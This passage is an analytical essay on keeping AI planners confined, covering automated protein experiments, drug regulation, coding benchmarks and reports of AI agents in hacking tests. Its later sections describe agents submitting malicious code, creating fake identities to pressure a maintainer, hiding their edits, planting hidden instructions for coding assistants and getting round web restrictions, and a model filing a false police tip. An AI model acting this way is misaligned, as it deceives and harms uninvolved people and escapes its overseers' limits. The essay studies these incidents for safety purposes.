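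GPT-5 designed plates with 78 recipes each, in four copies. Robots mixed the ingredients and measured the results, which GPT-5 used to design the next round. Six rounds over six months covered 29,527 recipes on 480 plates, and the whole project covered about 36,000 on 580. The protein's cost fell from $698 per gram, the best published figure, to $422, a 40% reduction, while the yield rose by 27%. OpenAI cautions in *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) that this was one protein in one system. When Smith and colleagues tried one of the recipes on twelve other proteins, six showed up clearly in a standard test.

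This was an outcome-specified task, because success depended on what happened in the wells, but it affected very little of the world. Each reaction took up 20 microlitres under an aluminium seal and usually finished within a day. Flattering the laboratory staff would not have changed how brightly a well glowed. A planner can therefore steer physical outcomes without a model of humans, at least over a day and inside a sealed well.

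The staff did the work that crossed that boundary. They wrote the robots' protocols, loaded the ingredients and replaced solutions that the robots couldn't dispense accurately. They bought many of the extra ingredients GPT-5 suggested, but most of the enzymes on its list weren't for sale. When the laboratory was busy, some plates stayed in the incubator for up to 30 hours instead of 20. Results improved sharply in the fourth round, after the researchers gave GPT-5 internet access, more detailed data and an earlier team's paper. The researchers had also improved the cell extract and the DNA, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from the model.

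A program checked every design for validity before the robots carried it out, but this action boundary let two badly flawed plates through. Every well had to contain 2 microlitres of a buffer solution, but on one plate GPT-5 overrode that amount to make room for other ingredients. The reactions exceeded the permitted volume, and the researchers added a rule against it. On a later plate, GPT-5 converted units incorrectly and left only glucose and ribose in every well, so no protein formed. Both mistakes were harmless, but the program, like the lists in blocks world, could block only what somebody had thought of.

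### What regulators accept as evidence

In January 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance on using AI to produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. Companies would state the question a model is meant to answer and how much depends on the answer, then show that the model is reliable enough for that purpose. The guidance doesn't cover drug discovery. Insilico doesn't have to prove to the FDA that PandaOmics correctly ranked TNIK above other targets, because the trials will test the drug regardless of how the company found it.

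In December 2025 the FDA approved the first AI tool for general use in drug trials, a program that helps pathologists score liver biopsies. A pathologist remains responsible for the result. In January 2026 the FDA and the European Medicines Agency issued ten shared principles for AI in drug development. Regulators can also make a drug easier to develop. In 2023 the FDA gave rentosertib orphan drug status, which brings tax credits and, if the drug is approved, a period of exclusive sales. Sameen reports in *Insilico Medicine Advances AI-Developed Rentosertib into Inhalation Trial* that China has given an inhaled version breakthrough status.

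The FDA is also trying to reduce animal testing. Under a plan from April 2025, it aims to make animal studies the exception in safety testing within three to five years, starting with antibodies. Computer models and laboratory-grown human tissue would replace many of these studies. In December 2025 the agency proposed dropping long monkey studies for some antibodies.

Replacing animal tests with computer models would make research less dependent on the monkey trade, but it could weaken a check on AI systems that design drugs. A system that searches for molecules a toxicity model rates as safe may find the model's errors instead, as protein designers did with AlphaFold. It can query a computer model a million times but get only a few results from animal tests, which are expensive but measure effects on real livers.

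### Limits on intelligence, or reasons to influence people

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei, the head of Anthropic, treats dependencies like these mainly as limits on what intelligence can achieve. He lists the speed of the outside world, missing data, inherent unpredictability, physical laws and constraints from humans. More intelligence doesn't make cells grow faster, for example. Even so, he predicts that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10.

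Amodei thinks trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, and the statistics support this. For an 80% chance of detecting an average difference *d* between two equal groups, a trial needs about

n = 16 × (σ / d)²

patients in each, where σ is how much individual results vary. The phase 2a figures suggest a σ of about 190 ml. A drug with an advantage of 60 ml would then need 320 patients in total, while one with an advantage of 120 ml would need only 80. At the pace of the phase 2a trial, that is the difference between 40 months of recruitment and 10.

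A better drug does not make rare side effects easier to find, though. If a side effect strikes one patient in a thousand, a trial that gives the drug to 160 people has an 85% chance of missing it, and one that gives it to 40 people has a 96% chance. Regulators would have good reason to ask for more patients even if the drug worked very well.

The other reading is that these dependencies give a planner a reason to model and influence people. Suppose its score is the number of people cured, which is roughly

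chance of approval × patients prescribed the drug × share who take it × share it cures.

Raising any of these by a tenth raises the score by a tenth. If better chemistry would take three years to do that and a campaign aimed at lung specialists would take three months, the planner will choose the campaign.

Drug companies are planners made up of people, and some have steered people outside the laboratory. In 2020 Purdue Pharma pleaded guilty to federal crimes that included paying doctors to prescribe more of its opioids. Purdue wanted revenue. A planner scored on cures would have no reason to sell a drug that harmed more people than it helped, but it would have a reason to rush a promising drug past a cautious regulator, and it might sincerely predict that this would save lives.

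Amodei's essay offers some support for this second reading. Amodei expects that over time intelligence "increasingly routes around the other factors". The examples include improving the clinical trial system and helping to create new jurisdictions where trials involve less bureaucracy. An AI could hardly help with that without understanding politicians and having some influence on them. Amodei wants this to happen within ethical limits, and says that an aligned AI would not want to break laws or harm people. Confinement is supposed to handle unaligned AI, which the essay leaves to discussions of risk.

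Both readings can be true of the same regulator. Chemistry42 cannot contact the FDA, and its molecules are scored long before the FDA sees them, so the regulator is only a delay for someone else to handle. For a planner with an email account and a five-year horizon, the regulator's decision is one more thing it could change. The AI that Amodei describes is closer to the second case, because it has internet access, orders materials and gives directions to people. The limits he describes are a good argument that such an AI would need years to cure most diseases, but not that it wouldn't try to influence regulators in the meantime. Nobody has run a drug programme with a planner scored on cures, so the second reading is inferred from incentives and from how companies behave.

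### Leaving the rest to people

Insilico's division of labour suggests how people can keep a planner narrow. PandaOmics lists possible targets, people choose one, and Chemistry42 designs molecules for it. Other people have the molecules made and deal with hospitals. If a supplier can't deliver an ingredient, a chemist can ask for a molecule that doesn't need it, and putting pressure on the supplier wouldn't help Chemistry42 design molecules. The company as a whole steers towards an outcome and needs to understand regulators, but its staff can supply that understanding. An AI that knew only medicine would need a similar staff around it.

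This arrangement has drawbacks. The staff have to guess which facts the planner needs, and they may guess wrong, as the early rounds at Ginkgo suggest. They also have to turn "cure this disease" into a goal a program can optimise, such as "block TNIK without harming the liver". If TNIK turns out to matter little in patients, even an excellent molecule won't help, and the company may find out only after years of trials. A planner whose work extended to the patients might detect the problem sooner, for example from doctors' reports on the first few people treated.

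Companies will therefore be tempted to connect the stages. They could begin by training the design program on which drugs succeeded in trials. Insilico has nominated 31 candidates and received permission to test 13 of them in people, so it has little such data so far, but a large drug company has much more. The program might then learn to favour diseases whose patients are easy to recruit. That would be useful, and fairly safe as long as the program could only propose molecules. If the company also used trial success to train an agent that both proposed molecules and wrote to the hospitals, the agent could raise its score by persuading reluctant patients to enrol.

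## Software engineering: users, maintainers and running systems

Most programs exist to do something for people. Software still looks easier than medicine to separate from the rest of the world, because a program is text that a computer can test in seconds, and nobody has to recruit patients. How much programmers have to know about the people their program serves depends on the kind of program. In 1980 Meir Lehman, a computer scientist who had studied how software grew at IBM, divided programs into three types. According to Expressions of Change's *Lehman's SPE-classfication* (2017), a formal specification completely defines what an *S-type* program does. A *P-type* program solves a problem that people can state precisely, but its solution has to rely on an approximation of the real world. An *E-type* program mechanises a human activity and becomes part of the world it serves.

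A doctors' surgery might need all three types of program. A program that sorts a list of appointments by time is S-type, and anyone can check its output. One that sets appointment lengths to keep the average wait under ten minutes is P-type, because the target is exact but the program has to estimate how long consultations take. A program that lets patients book online is E-type. If it releases the week's appointments at eight on Monday morning, patients learn to log in at eight. Those who miss out book an extra appointment the following week, and some of them don't turn up. The surgery then wants to double-book, which the program wasn't designed to allow.

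Sorting the list is an output-specified task, and running the booking service is an outcome-specified one. The waiting-time program can become wrong without anyone changing it, for instance when a bad flu season makes consultations longer. The booking program can also cause the changes that make it wrong. Lehman concluded that a program in use has to keep changing or become less and less useful, and that its structure grows more complicated unless somebody works to simplify it. *Programs, life cycles, and laws of software evolution* (2020), a commentary on Lehman's paper, found these problems just as relevant forty years later. The planner's time horizon therefore matters a great deal, because the booking program needs only to work on launch day, but its success six months later depends on how patients have reacted to it.

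### Hiding decisions behind interfaces

Programmers can create boundaries within their own programs, while doctors have to hope that their domain already has them. Winograd, for example, could keep outside influences away from SHRDLU's blocks because he had made the blocks' world.

The classic account of how to do this is Parnas's *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (1972). His example is a small program that makes an index by rotating the words in each line of text and sorting the results alphabetically. The conventional design has one module, or self-contained part, for each step. Nearly every module then depends on how the program stores the lines, so a programmer who changes the storage has to rewrite them all.

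Parnas instead designed each module to hide a design decision. One module stores the lines, and the others can request, for example, the third character of the second word of line 40. The requests that a module accepts are its *interface*. Someone who finds a better way to store the lines can rewrite that module without changing the others. Programmers call this *information hiding*, and it does for a program roughly what thick walls do for Simon's building. It also suits a confined planner, which could rewrite the storage module knowing only the interface.

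However, a change inside a module can affect other programs even when its interface stays the same. Suppose the surgery's booking module returns each date as text, with 3 April 2027 written as 03/04/2027. A new version puts the month first. The interface still specifies a date as text, but the program that sends reminders still reads the day first. For 221 days of the year, it reads a month number above 12 and reports an error. For 12 days, such as 1 January, the day and month are the same number, so the program gets the date right and a test using one of those dates would miss the fault. The other 132 days become different valid dates without causing an error, so a patient with an appointment on 3 April gets a reminder for 4 March.

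An interface that returned the day, month and year separately would prevent this mistake. But other programs may also depend on how fast a module responds, the order of its results or the wording of its error messages. Hyrum's law, named after Hyrum Wright of Google, is that if an interface has enough users, somebody will depend on anything it can be observed to do. So whether a change to a module is safe depends partly on other people's programs. A planner can run those programs' tests if they are all in the same company, but it may have no way to find out what strangers' programs rely on.

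### Passing tests and satisfying maintainers

Few programs have a formal specification, so programmers mostly use tests instead. SWE-bench Verified, for a time the best-known benchmark for AI programmers, has 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Each problem looks like an output-specified task, because the AI gets the project's code and a description of a fault, and has to write a fix that passes tests it can't see.

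OpenAI, which had created this version of the benchmark, stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve. Experienced engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138. In 35.5%, the tests required a particular implementation, and in 18.8% they checked for features that the description didn't mention. One set of tests imported a function called "get_annotation", a name that the description never gave, so a programmer who fixed the fault with a function of any other name would have failed.

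Those flawed problems make up about 82 of the 500. If they can't be solved without inside information, a model that lacks it can score at most about 84%. The best model had already reached 80.9%. But some models had inside information because they had seen the projects' code during training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. While working on one of them, it recalled roughly which version of the software had introduced a setting that the tests required. So although the task looked like a self-contained puzzle, success depended partly on knowing what particular people had done.

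In a later analysis of coding benchmarks, OpenAI attributed such flaws to the fact that programmers had written the bug reports and tests for each other, often during long discussions that they could assume readers had followed.

Maintainers may also reject work that passes the tests. Programmers submit a change as a *pull request*, which the project's maintainers examine and may *merge* into the shared code. Four maintainers from three of the SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. They approved only 68% of the human-written changes that the same projects had already merged, but even after an adjustment for this inconsistency, they would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. Some of the AI-written changes broke other code or didn't properly fix the fault, while others ignored the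 project's style. The AIs dated from 2024 and 2025 and had no chance to respond to criticism, as a human contributor would, so these results probably understate what current AIs can do.

A newer benchmark scores solutions by the maintainers' standards. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* reports that more than 20 leading open-source developers wrote tasks from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task, and set criteria for whether they would merge the result. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) describes a harder version from October 2026. Any solution that fails an essential criterion gets zero. Some criteria cover things the instructions leave out but a careful programmer would notice, such as a second copy of the same bug elsewhere in the code.

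Claude Opus 5.5 had the best score at launch, 45.5%, compared with 54.6% on the previous version. Claude Fable 5.2 raised this to 49.1% in November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. These are weighted scores, so they don't mean that maintainers would merge 49% of the changes. The standard is also higher than in many real projects, since in 80% of the tasks the reference answer differs from the change the project originally merged.

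An AI that does well on FrontierCode has to infer what maintainers want, which requires some model of humans. But it can infer a lot of this from the code itself. If a project has one function for handling dates and uses it in forty places, the maintainers presumably won't want a second one. Knowing such habits is of little use for manipulating anyone, as is knowing the shift times that help a planner fill buses. An AI can learn more from the maintainers' discussions, including who gives way in an argument and who approves changes late on a Friday. It wouldn't need those details for most tasks, but a general language model has usually read plenty of such discussions.

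### From written code to software people use

Merging more code has drawbacks if people have to maintain it. In June 2025 the head of technology at a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and found that the company reached this target in the tenth month. The average rose from 21.2 pull requests per active developer per month to 44.3. The researchers' cautious estimate is that developers' own use of AI raised output to about 1.5 times its earlier level. They could not determine how much of the remaining increase, which affected all developers at once, was also due to AI.

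Reviewers were the bottleneck. The total number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose by half, so each had about twice as many to deal with. The share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with at least one written comment from a human fell from 39% to 21%. Automated review filled the gap. Since the total had tripled as well, the number of changes that no human reviewed must have grown roughly ninefold:

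3.1 × 32% / 11% ≈ 9.

This did not cause an obvious drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid earlier ones stayed about the same, and AI-written changes were not followed by an unusual number of bug fixes. But He and colleagues had no data on failures in production or on how hard the code will be to maintain, which are the problems most likely to show up later.

The gains also differed with the age of the repository, which bears on confinement. In code repositories created since 2022, using AI raised a developer's output by 44%. In older repositories, the estimated gain was 12%, too small to distinguish from zero. Lehman's claim that programs grow more complicated would explain this, since a change to old code can affect more things that nobody wrote down. But the newer repositories also used more modern technology, and the data can't separate the two explanations.

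Merged code must go through further steps before it satisfies users, and *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measured how much of AI's effect remains after them. The study compared more than 100,000 developers who had adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. With all the tools together, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, *commits* (saved batches of changes) rose by 180%. The number of projects people worked on rose by 50%, and releases, the packaged versions meant for users, rose by 30%.

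They explain the shrinking effect by supposing that each step combines the output of the step before with human effort, and that the two are poor substitutes. Their estimated elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one can replace the other, is 0.25. To see what that means, take a single step in which code C and human effort H count equally and both start at 1. The output is then

(½C⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3).

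If AI doubles the amount of code and people work no harder, output rises by 21%. Even with unlimited code, output rises by only 26%, because people still have to decide what to release and check that it works. The equal weights are only an illustration, but any weights would put some limit on output.

The last step depends on the public. Since mid-2025, new apps have become more common in three of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen in any of them. The apps may be worse, or people may need time to discover them. The study doesn't cover software that companies write for their own use, which may already have users waiting for it.

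These figures show how much the measure of success changes what an AI has to understand. An agent scored on commits can ignore other people, but one scored on merged pull requests has to satisfy reviewers, and one scored on downloads has to please the public, or at least write convincing reviews of its own app. In an article on the study, MIT Sloan quotes Demirer saying that AI can clear bottlenecks in processes that aren't defined by technical or institutional knowledge. The remaining bottlenecks depend on what people in an organisation know about each other and their systems, which is a problem for anyone who wants to keep a planner ignorant of people.

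Security flaws found by AI are also waiting for human attention. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, November 2026) covers a critical review of Anthropic's public list of these flaws. The security firm VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to maintainers, so about 4% had a recorded fix. An AI can often prove that a flaw exists by making a program crash. The maintainer has to fix it without breaking anything that users rely on, and users then have to install the new version. Many maintainers are volunteers with other jobs.

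### What 180 million lines of proof leave out

Formal proof can make part of software engineering almost as self-contained as mathematics. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source code libraries. Anthropic did the work with Theorem, a company that specialises in such proofs. Verifying a single operating system kernel, seL4, had once taken experts 20 person-years.

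The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by running small test programs on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. This finds many bugs but can never rule them out, since even a 100-byte input has about 10²⁴¹ possible values. A proof can cover all those values at once. A typical proof shows that a test program cannot crash with a memory error, such as reading beyond the end of a list, on any input up to a certain size. Claude sometimes had to fix bugs before this property was true. According to *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026), the proofs concern the compiled code, which is the set of instructions the processor carries out. So a mistake in translating the programmer's text into those instructions can't undermine the proofs.

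Proof checkers verify these proofs just as they verify proofs of theorems, so the scoring boundary is about as good as it is in mathematics. People drew that boundary by choosing the property, the kind of processor, the maximum input size and the test program. A guarantee for a single-threaded test program on a RISC-V chip doesn't cover longer inputs, concurrent programs, or parts of the library the test program never uses.

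It also doesn't cover programs that do the wrong thing without crashing. Suppose a patient can see somebody else's appointments by changing one digit in a web address. The surgery's program has no memory error and does exactly what its code specifies, but any patient would call it broken. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with such *logic bugs*, in which software violates the implicit rules for how it should work. They rarely produce the signals that automated tools look for. Of four ways to find them with language models, the simplest worked best.

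Recognising the surgery's bug requires knowing that patients expect privacy. A language model learns this from human writing. An AI with knowledge only of programming could find every memory error in the booking program and still miss the bug in this page, unless somebody had written down the privacy rule. Keeping an AI ignorant of people would therefore make it worse at an important part of computer security, even though that part looks purely technical.

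Tolmach and Klaus (2026) make a similar point about specifications in *The proof is in the spec*. In a case they discuss, Boris Cherny, who leads work on Anthropic's coding tool, had Claude Opus 5.5 translate one of the company's software kits into formal logic. A couple of short prompts produced 16 pull requests with bug fixes. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company and so have some interest in the matter, welcome this as a way to find bugs but argue that it doesn't establish that the code is correct. The formal model may differ from the code and, as in mathematics, the specification may not be the intended one. As proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing what to prove. In Lehman's terms, people have to separate S-type tasks from an E-type program, and somebody must do this again when users change what they want from the program.

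### Monitoring a training run and serving a model

Such entanglement seems to make it harder for OpenAI's agents to do the company's own engineering work without help. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that, without help, the agents completed 79% of research tasks that involved monitoring a model's training, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve a model to users.

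This may be because some tasks depend more on their surroundings than others. Code that serves a model has to handle many users at once, run fast enough on particular chips and fit in with systems that other teams are changing. An agent that monitors a training run can watch a few numbers and raise an alarm when one looks wrong.

But a training run is just as entangled with the outside world. It uses thousands of chips, and it can fail because of a loose cable or a bad batch of data. The monitoring task is easier because the agent may only have to notice a problem, such as a number that has stopped falling, while somebody else finds the cause. If the task were to keep the run going for a month, whatever happened, the success rate might well be much closer to 25%.

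The gap between the two percentages may also have causes unrelated to boundaries. Writing fast code for serving models may be harder, take longer or have a stricter test of success. Nobody seems to have compared tasks of equal length and difficulty that differ only in how many outside systems they touch. Entanglement probably accounts for part of the gap, but these figures come from different kinds of work and can't establish how much. The difference between new and old repositories is somewhat better evidence because it concerns the same company and the same kind of work, but those tasks may also differ in length and difficulty.

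### Who keeps the boundary in place

For a confined planner, the important question about a software task is who would notice if something outside it began to matter.

| Task | What decides success | Who maintains the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Sort a list of appointments | A short specification | Hardly anyone needs to |
| Prove that a library has no memory errors | A proof checker | People who choose the property and the conditions |
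| Rewrite a module behind an interface | Tests, and whatever other programs rely on | Programmers who keep the interface stable |
| Fix a bug in an old project | The maintainers' judgement | Reviewers who know what the code is connected to |
| Run a booking service for a year | What patients and staff do | Operators, for as long as they can keep up |

The first two tasks could go to a planner with no information about people, and the proofs for the 123 libraries show that such tasks can be very valuable. Rewriting a module could also go to such a planner if the interface is narrow and its users' tests are good. For an old project, the planner needs either a fair amount of background information or a reviewer who has it. The booking service has no lasting boundary, because the program has to handle patients' reactions.

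An AI software engineer still doesn't have to be dangerous. It can know what patients expect without having any way to contact them. But the action boundary is weaker in software, because a program starts to act as soon as somebody runs it, with whatever access that person has given it, whereas a drug designer's molecule does nothing until a factory makes it. An agent that can only propose changes to the booking program has no direct effect on patients, but once the surgery installs one of those changes, the agent's code can send messages to all of them.

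The pull request is one of the more important safeguards in the field because a person reviews the agent's changes before they reach the running system. It works only if the reviewer understands the change. At the company that He and colleagues studied, reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment, and towards the end of the study the company began using AI to review and automatically approve some changes.

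## AI agents that acted on real people and websites during tests

In July 2026 an AI agent, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, tried to deceive a reviewer of this kind in a project unrelated to its task. It was taking a hacking test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the agent's task was to find a *flag*, a protected piece of data, on a simulated computer network.

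AISI had left the agents connected to the internet because they needed to download tools and a human attacker would have internet access too. It had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which normally block dangerous behaviour. Nobody had told the agents to stay off the internet or to leave people alone. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to conclude that it couldn't solve the task without going out of bounds, but agents also went out of bounds in runs with correct instructions.

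AISI ran the test 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created several fake identities to pressure the maintainer into approving it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new name. It also sent deceptive messages to real people and planted hidden instructions for their AI coding assistants. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found the messages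 and reused its accounts.

The maintainer refused the code. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped every run within an hour. It has found no evidence of real-world harm, but it says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented a worse outcome.

### An answer that has to be fetched

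The flag is a short piece of text that a program can check, like a proof, without any record of how the agent found it. That isn't enough to make this task safe, because the agent can't deduce a secret stored on another machine the way a mathematician can find a proof by thinking. It has to act to get the secret, so outcome-steering enters during the search even though the scoring boundary holds. Judging only the output confines a planner if it can work out the answer from what it already has. Otherwise, someone has to limit what it can reach while it searches.

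*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), AISI's technical report on the incident, explains that the agent found the project by searching GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for anything that matched the theme of the exercise. The maintainer was unrelated to the test and was an obstacle only in the agent's own plan, so taking over the project would presumably have brought the agent no closer to the flag.

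There was therefore a fairly good causal boundary between the test network and the maintainer, but it didn't protect the maintainer. Weak links to the outside limit what a planner can gain from outsiders, but not what it may do to them if it wrongly expects to gain something.

### Replaying the attack

During the run, the agent called the people it was targeting "personas", but in August AISI could not say how far the agent had believed it was in a fictional scenario. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) introduced a second investigation, in which Järviniemi and colleagues tested how much this belief mattered.

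The researchers used the notes that the model had written to itself. On a long task, a model regularly replaces the record of its work with a summary so that it doesn't run out of space. The researchers took the summary from just before the agent submitted the malicious code and removed the wording that described real people as simulated. They then added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer's account was much older than the exercise, that the maintainer was not an authorised target, and that an attack would have consequences for real people. In some runs the model continued the task while another AI made up the internet's responses, so that nobody could be harmed. In others the researchers asked the model about the maintainer.

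With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be out of scope and would harm a real person, but its behaviour didn't change. With all 16 clarifications, it still attacked or prepared to attack in all 25 runs, so the true rate is very likely above 85%. The researchers then added a section headed with an explicit order not to attack, and the number fell to 3 out of 25.

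Mythos 5 had poor reasons for thinking that the maintainer was simulated. The most common was that the project contained a file of instructions for Claude, though many real programmers' projects have one. The model also cited the project's resemblance to the theme of the exercise, though it had found the project by searching for ones that matched the theme. Sometimes it argued that no genuine exercise would require an attack on an uninvolved person, so the maintainer must be involved. Järviniemi and colleagues found 15 kinds of invalid argument, and all of them supported the conclusion that would let the model carry on.

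When the researchers questioned Mythos 5 after every turn, it answered more and more often that the maintainer was simulated and that the attack would help it find the flag. But when another model reviewed what Mythos 5 had seen in the meantime, it found evidence against any connection between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 of the 25 runs, and evidence for a connection in one.

### Belief, honesty or an open door

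If the agent attacked because it believed the setting was simulated, it should have attacked less as evidence accumulated that the setting was real. The replays are strong evidence against this explanation, at least for Mythos 5. The model raised the possibility of simulated responses in only 9% of the replays, even though the replays were simulations.

Whether a model believes it is acting on the real internet still has some effect on what it does. In September Anthropic assessed four other incidents, in which Claude models had reached the real internet during hacking exercises that were supposed to be offline. In one, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed. When researchers replayed this incident with stronger hints that the internet was real, the model kept attacking and stopped only when they gave it unambiguous evidence. In another incident,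 an unreleased model stopped once it worked out that it was on the real internet, but it kept going in most of the replays. Anthropic initially explained the incidents by what the models believed, but it now thinks it relied too much on what they said they believed.

Weak honesty training is another possible explanation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026), Anthropic called the conduct in AISI's test "a severe form of dishonesty". A generally dishonest model should also lie about what it is doing, but the evidence for this is mixed. In AISI's replays, Mythos 5 often answered truthfully and condemned its own plan. In Anthropic's September tests, however, it was more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answer. Dishonesty also can't explain the whole attack, since a model could break into a stranger's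 computer without lying to anyone. None of the replays compared versions of a model with more and less honesty training, so they can't rule this explanation out.

The agent couldn't have reached the maintainer without an open internet connection. But access doesn't fully explain its behavior, since Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 21% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol, with the same access, did so in only 3%. An agent's training also has a lot to do with whether it takes the actions that an open boundary allows.

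The replays best fit a model that keeps pursuing its task and finds reasons to think it is allowed to. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning", and Anthropic describes a combination of biased reasoning and recklessness. Whether the maintainer is a real person doesn't affect whether the agent finds the flag, which may be why learning that the maintainer was real changed what the model said but not what it did. A direct prohibition mostly worked. Anthropic found something similar with another model, Claude Opus 4.7, which knew that its target was a real company but assumed the attack was allowed. Clues that nobody had authorised the attack made Opus 4.7 much less likely to proceed.

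One of the 16 clarifications was that no machine on the test network used the project, so the attack could not lead to the flag. Mythos 5 attacked anyway, which a planner choosing the best route to its goal would not have done. Someone who had included that fact in a diagram of its control incentives would have concluded that the maintainer was safe. Such diagrams describe what a planner would gain, and an agent that misjudges its gains can be dangerous to people it has no reason to influence.

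In the replays, however, the edited notes still listed the attack among the next steps, so the model may partly have been following its own plan. Users also normally give orders in their instructions to a model rather than in its notes, and an order in the instructions might work more than 22 times out of 25.

### Newer models

To find out whether this was an isolated incident, Järviniemi and colleagues wrote 100 other simulated hacking challenges, each beginning with notes on a long series of failed attempts, and counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

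| Model | Runs in which it tried | Main reason for holding back in other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
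| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The right-hand column qualifies the percentages. GPT-5.5 never attacked, but mostly because it expected to fail, so a more capable model with the same inclinations might have attacked. The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low because about three quarters of its runs ended early when it ran out of space.

The newest Claude models look much safer, which could be due to better training or to their suspicion that they were being tested. They suspected an ethics test far more often than Mythos 5, which raised the idea in only 2% of runs. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test might behave worse when it doesn't. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about how much of the improvement comes from training. Anthropic's September assessment offers some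 evidence for training, because adding more alignment exercises reduced biased reasoning in a separate test. AISI says it can't tell the two explanations apart. For GPT-6 Astra, the tests may instead overstate how much it would attack on the real internet, because it stated in 89% of runs that the responses it was getting were fabricated.

The rates also depend heavily on the scenario. When Anthropic built an exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. AISI's challenges had produced rates of 1% or less for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. None of these rates measure how likely a model is to attack somebody in ordinary use. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely there, while AISI said in August that it could not yet tell how likely it is outside tests.

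### A false tip about a murder

An agent can also affect people who aren't obstacles to its task. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes four kinds of behaviour. Claude models used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on their own tool for fetching web pages. Some of the sites belonged to American federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic says the cases had minimal effects and were much less serious than the hacking incidents.

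Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page asked for information about an unsolved murder. In the Philadelphia police's form, the model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description. Its instructions ruled out logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but didn't mention forms.

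The police system marked the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it. According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), the model sent the tip on 18 July and Anthropic found it in its logs on 28 September, 72 days later. The police called the delay unacceptable.

Haiku 4.5's whole task was to fill in the form. It had no detective to get past, and what happened at the police station afterwards made no difference to the task. This case is closer to the bus program that makes nurses late than to the attack on the maintainer, and giving the model a better-chosen goal might not have helped. A list of forbidden actions failed because it didn't include the harmful one. Similarly, the program that checked GPT-5's experiments let through mistakes that nobody had foreseen.

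Both the tip and the fake accounts drew on knowledge of how people write and what persuades them. An AI that had never learned about people could hardly have produced either, which counts in favour of knowledge boundaries. But Opus 5.5 presumably knows at least as much about people as Mythos 5, and it didn't attack the maintainer in the replays. An agent also needs to know something about people to recognise that it shouldn't use a murder inquiry for an example task.

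### Closing the connection

Both organisations responded mainly by tightening the action boundary. AISI is adding detailed controls on what its hacking tests can reach online, and testers must now justify internet access each time instead of getting it by default. AISI is also adding monitors that can block an action as it happens, and checks that each task has a permitted solution. Anthropic has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

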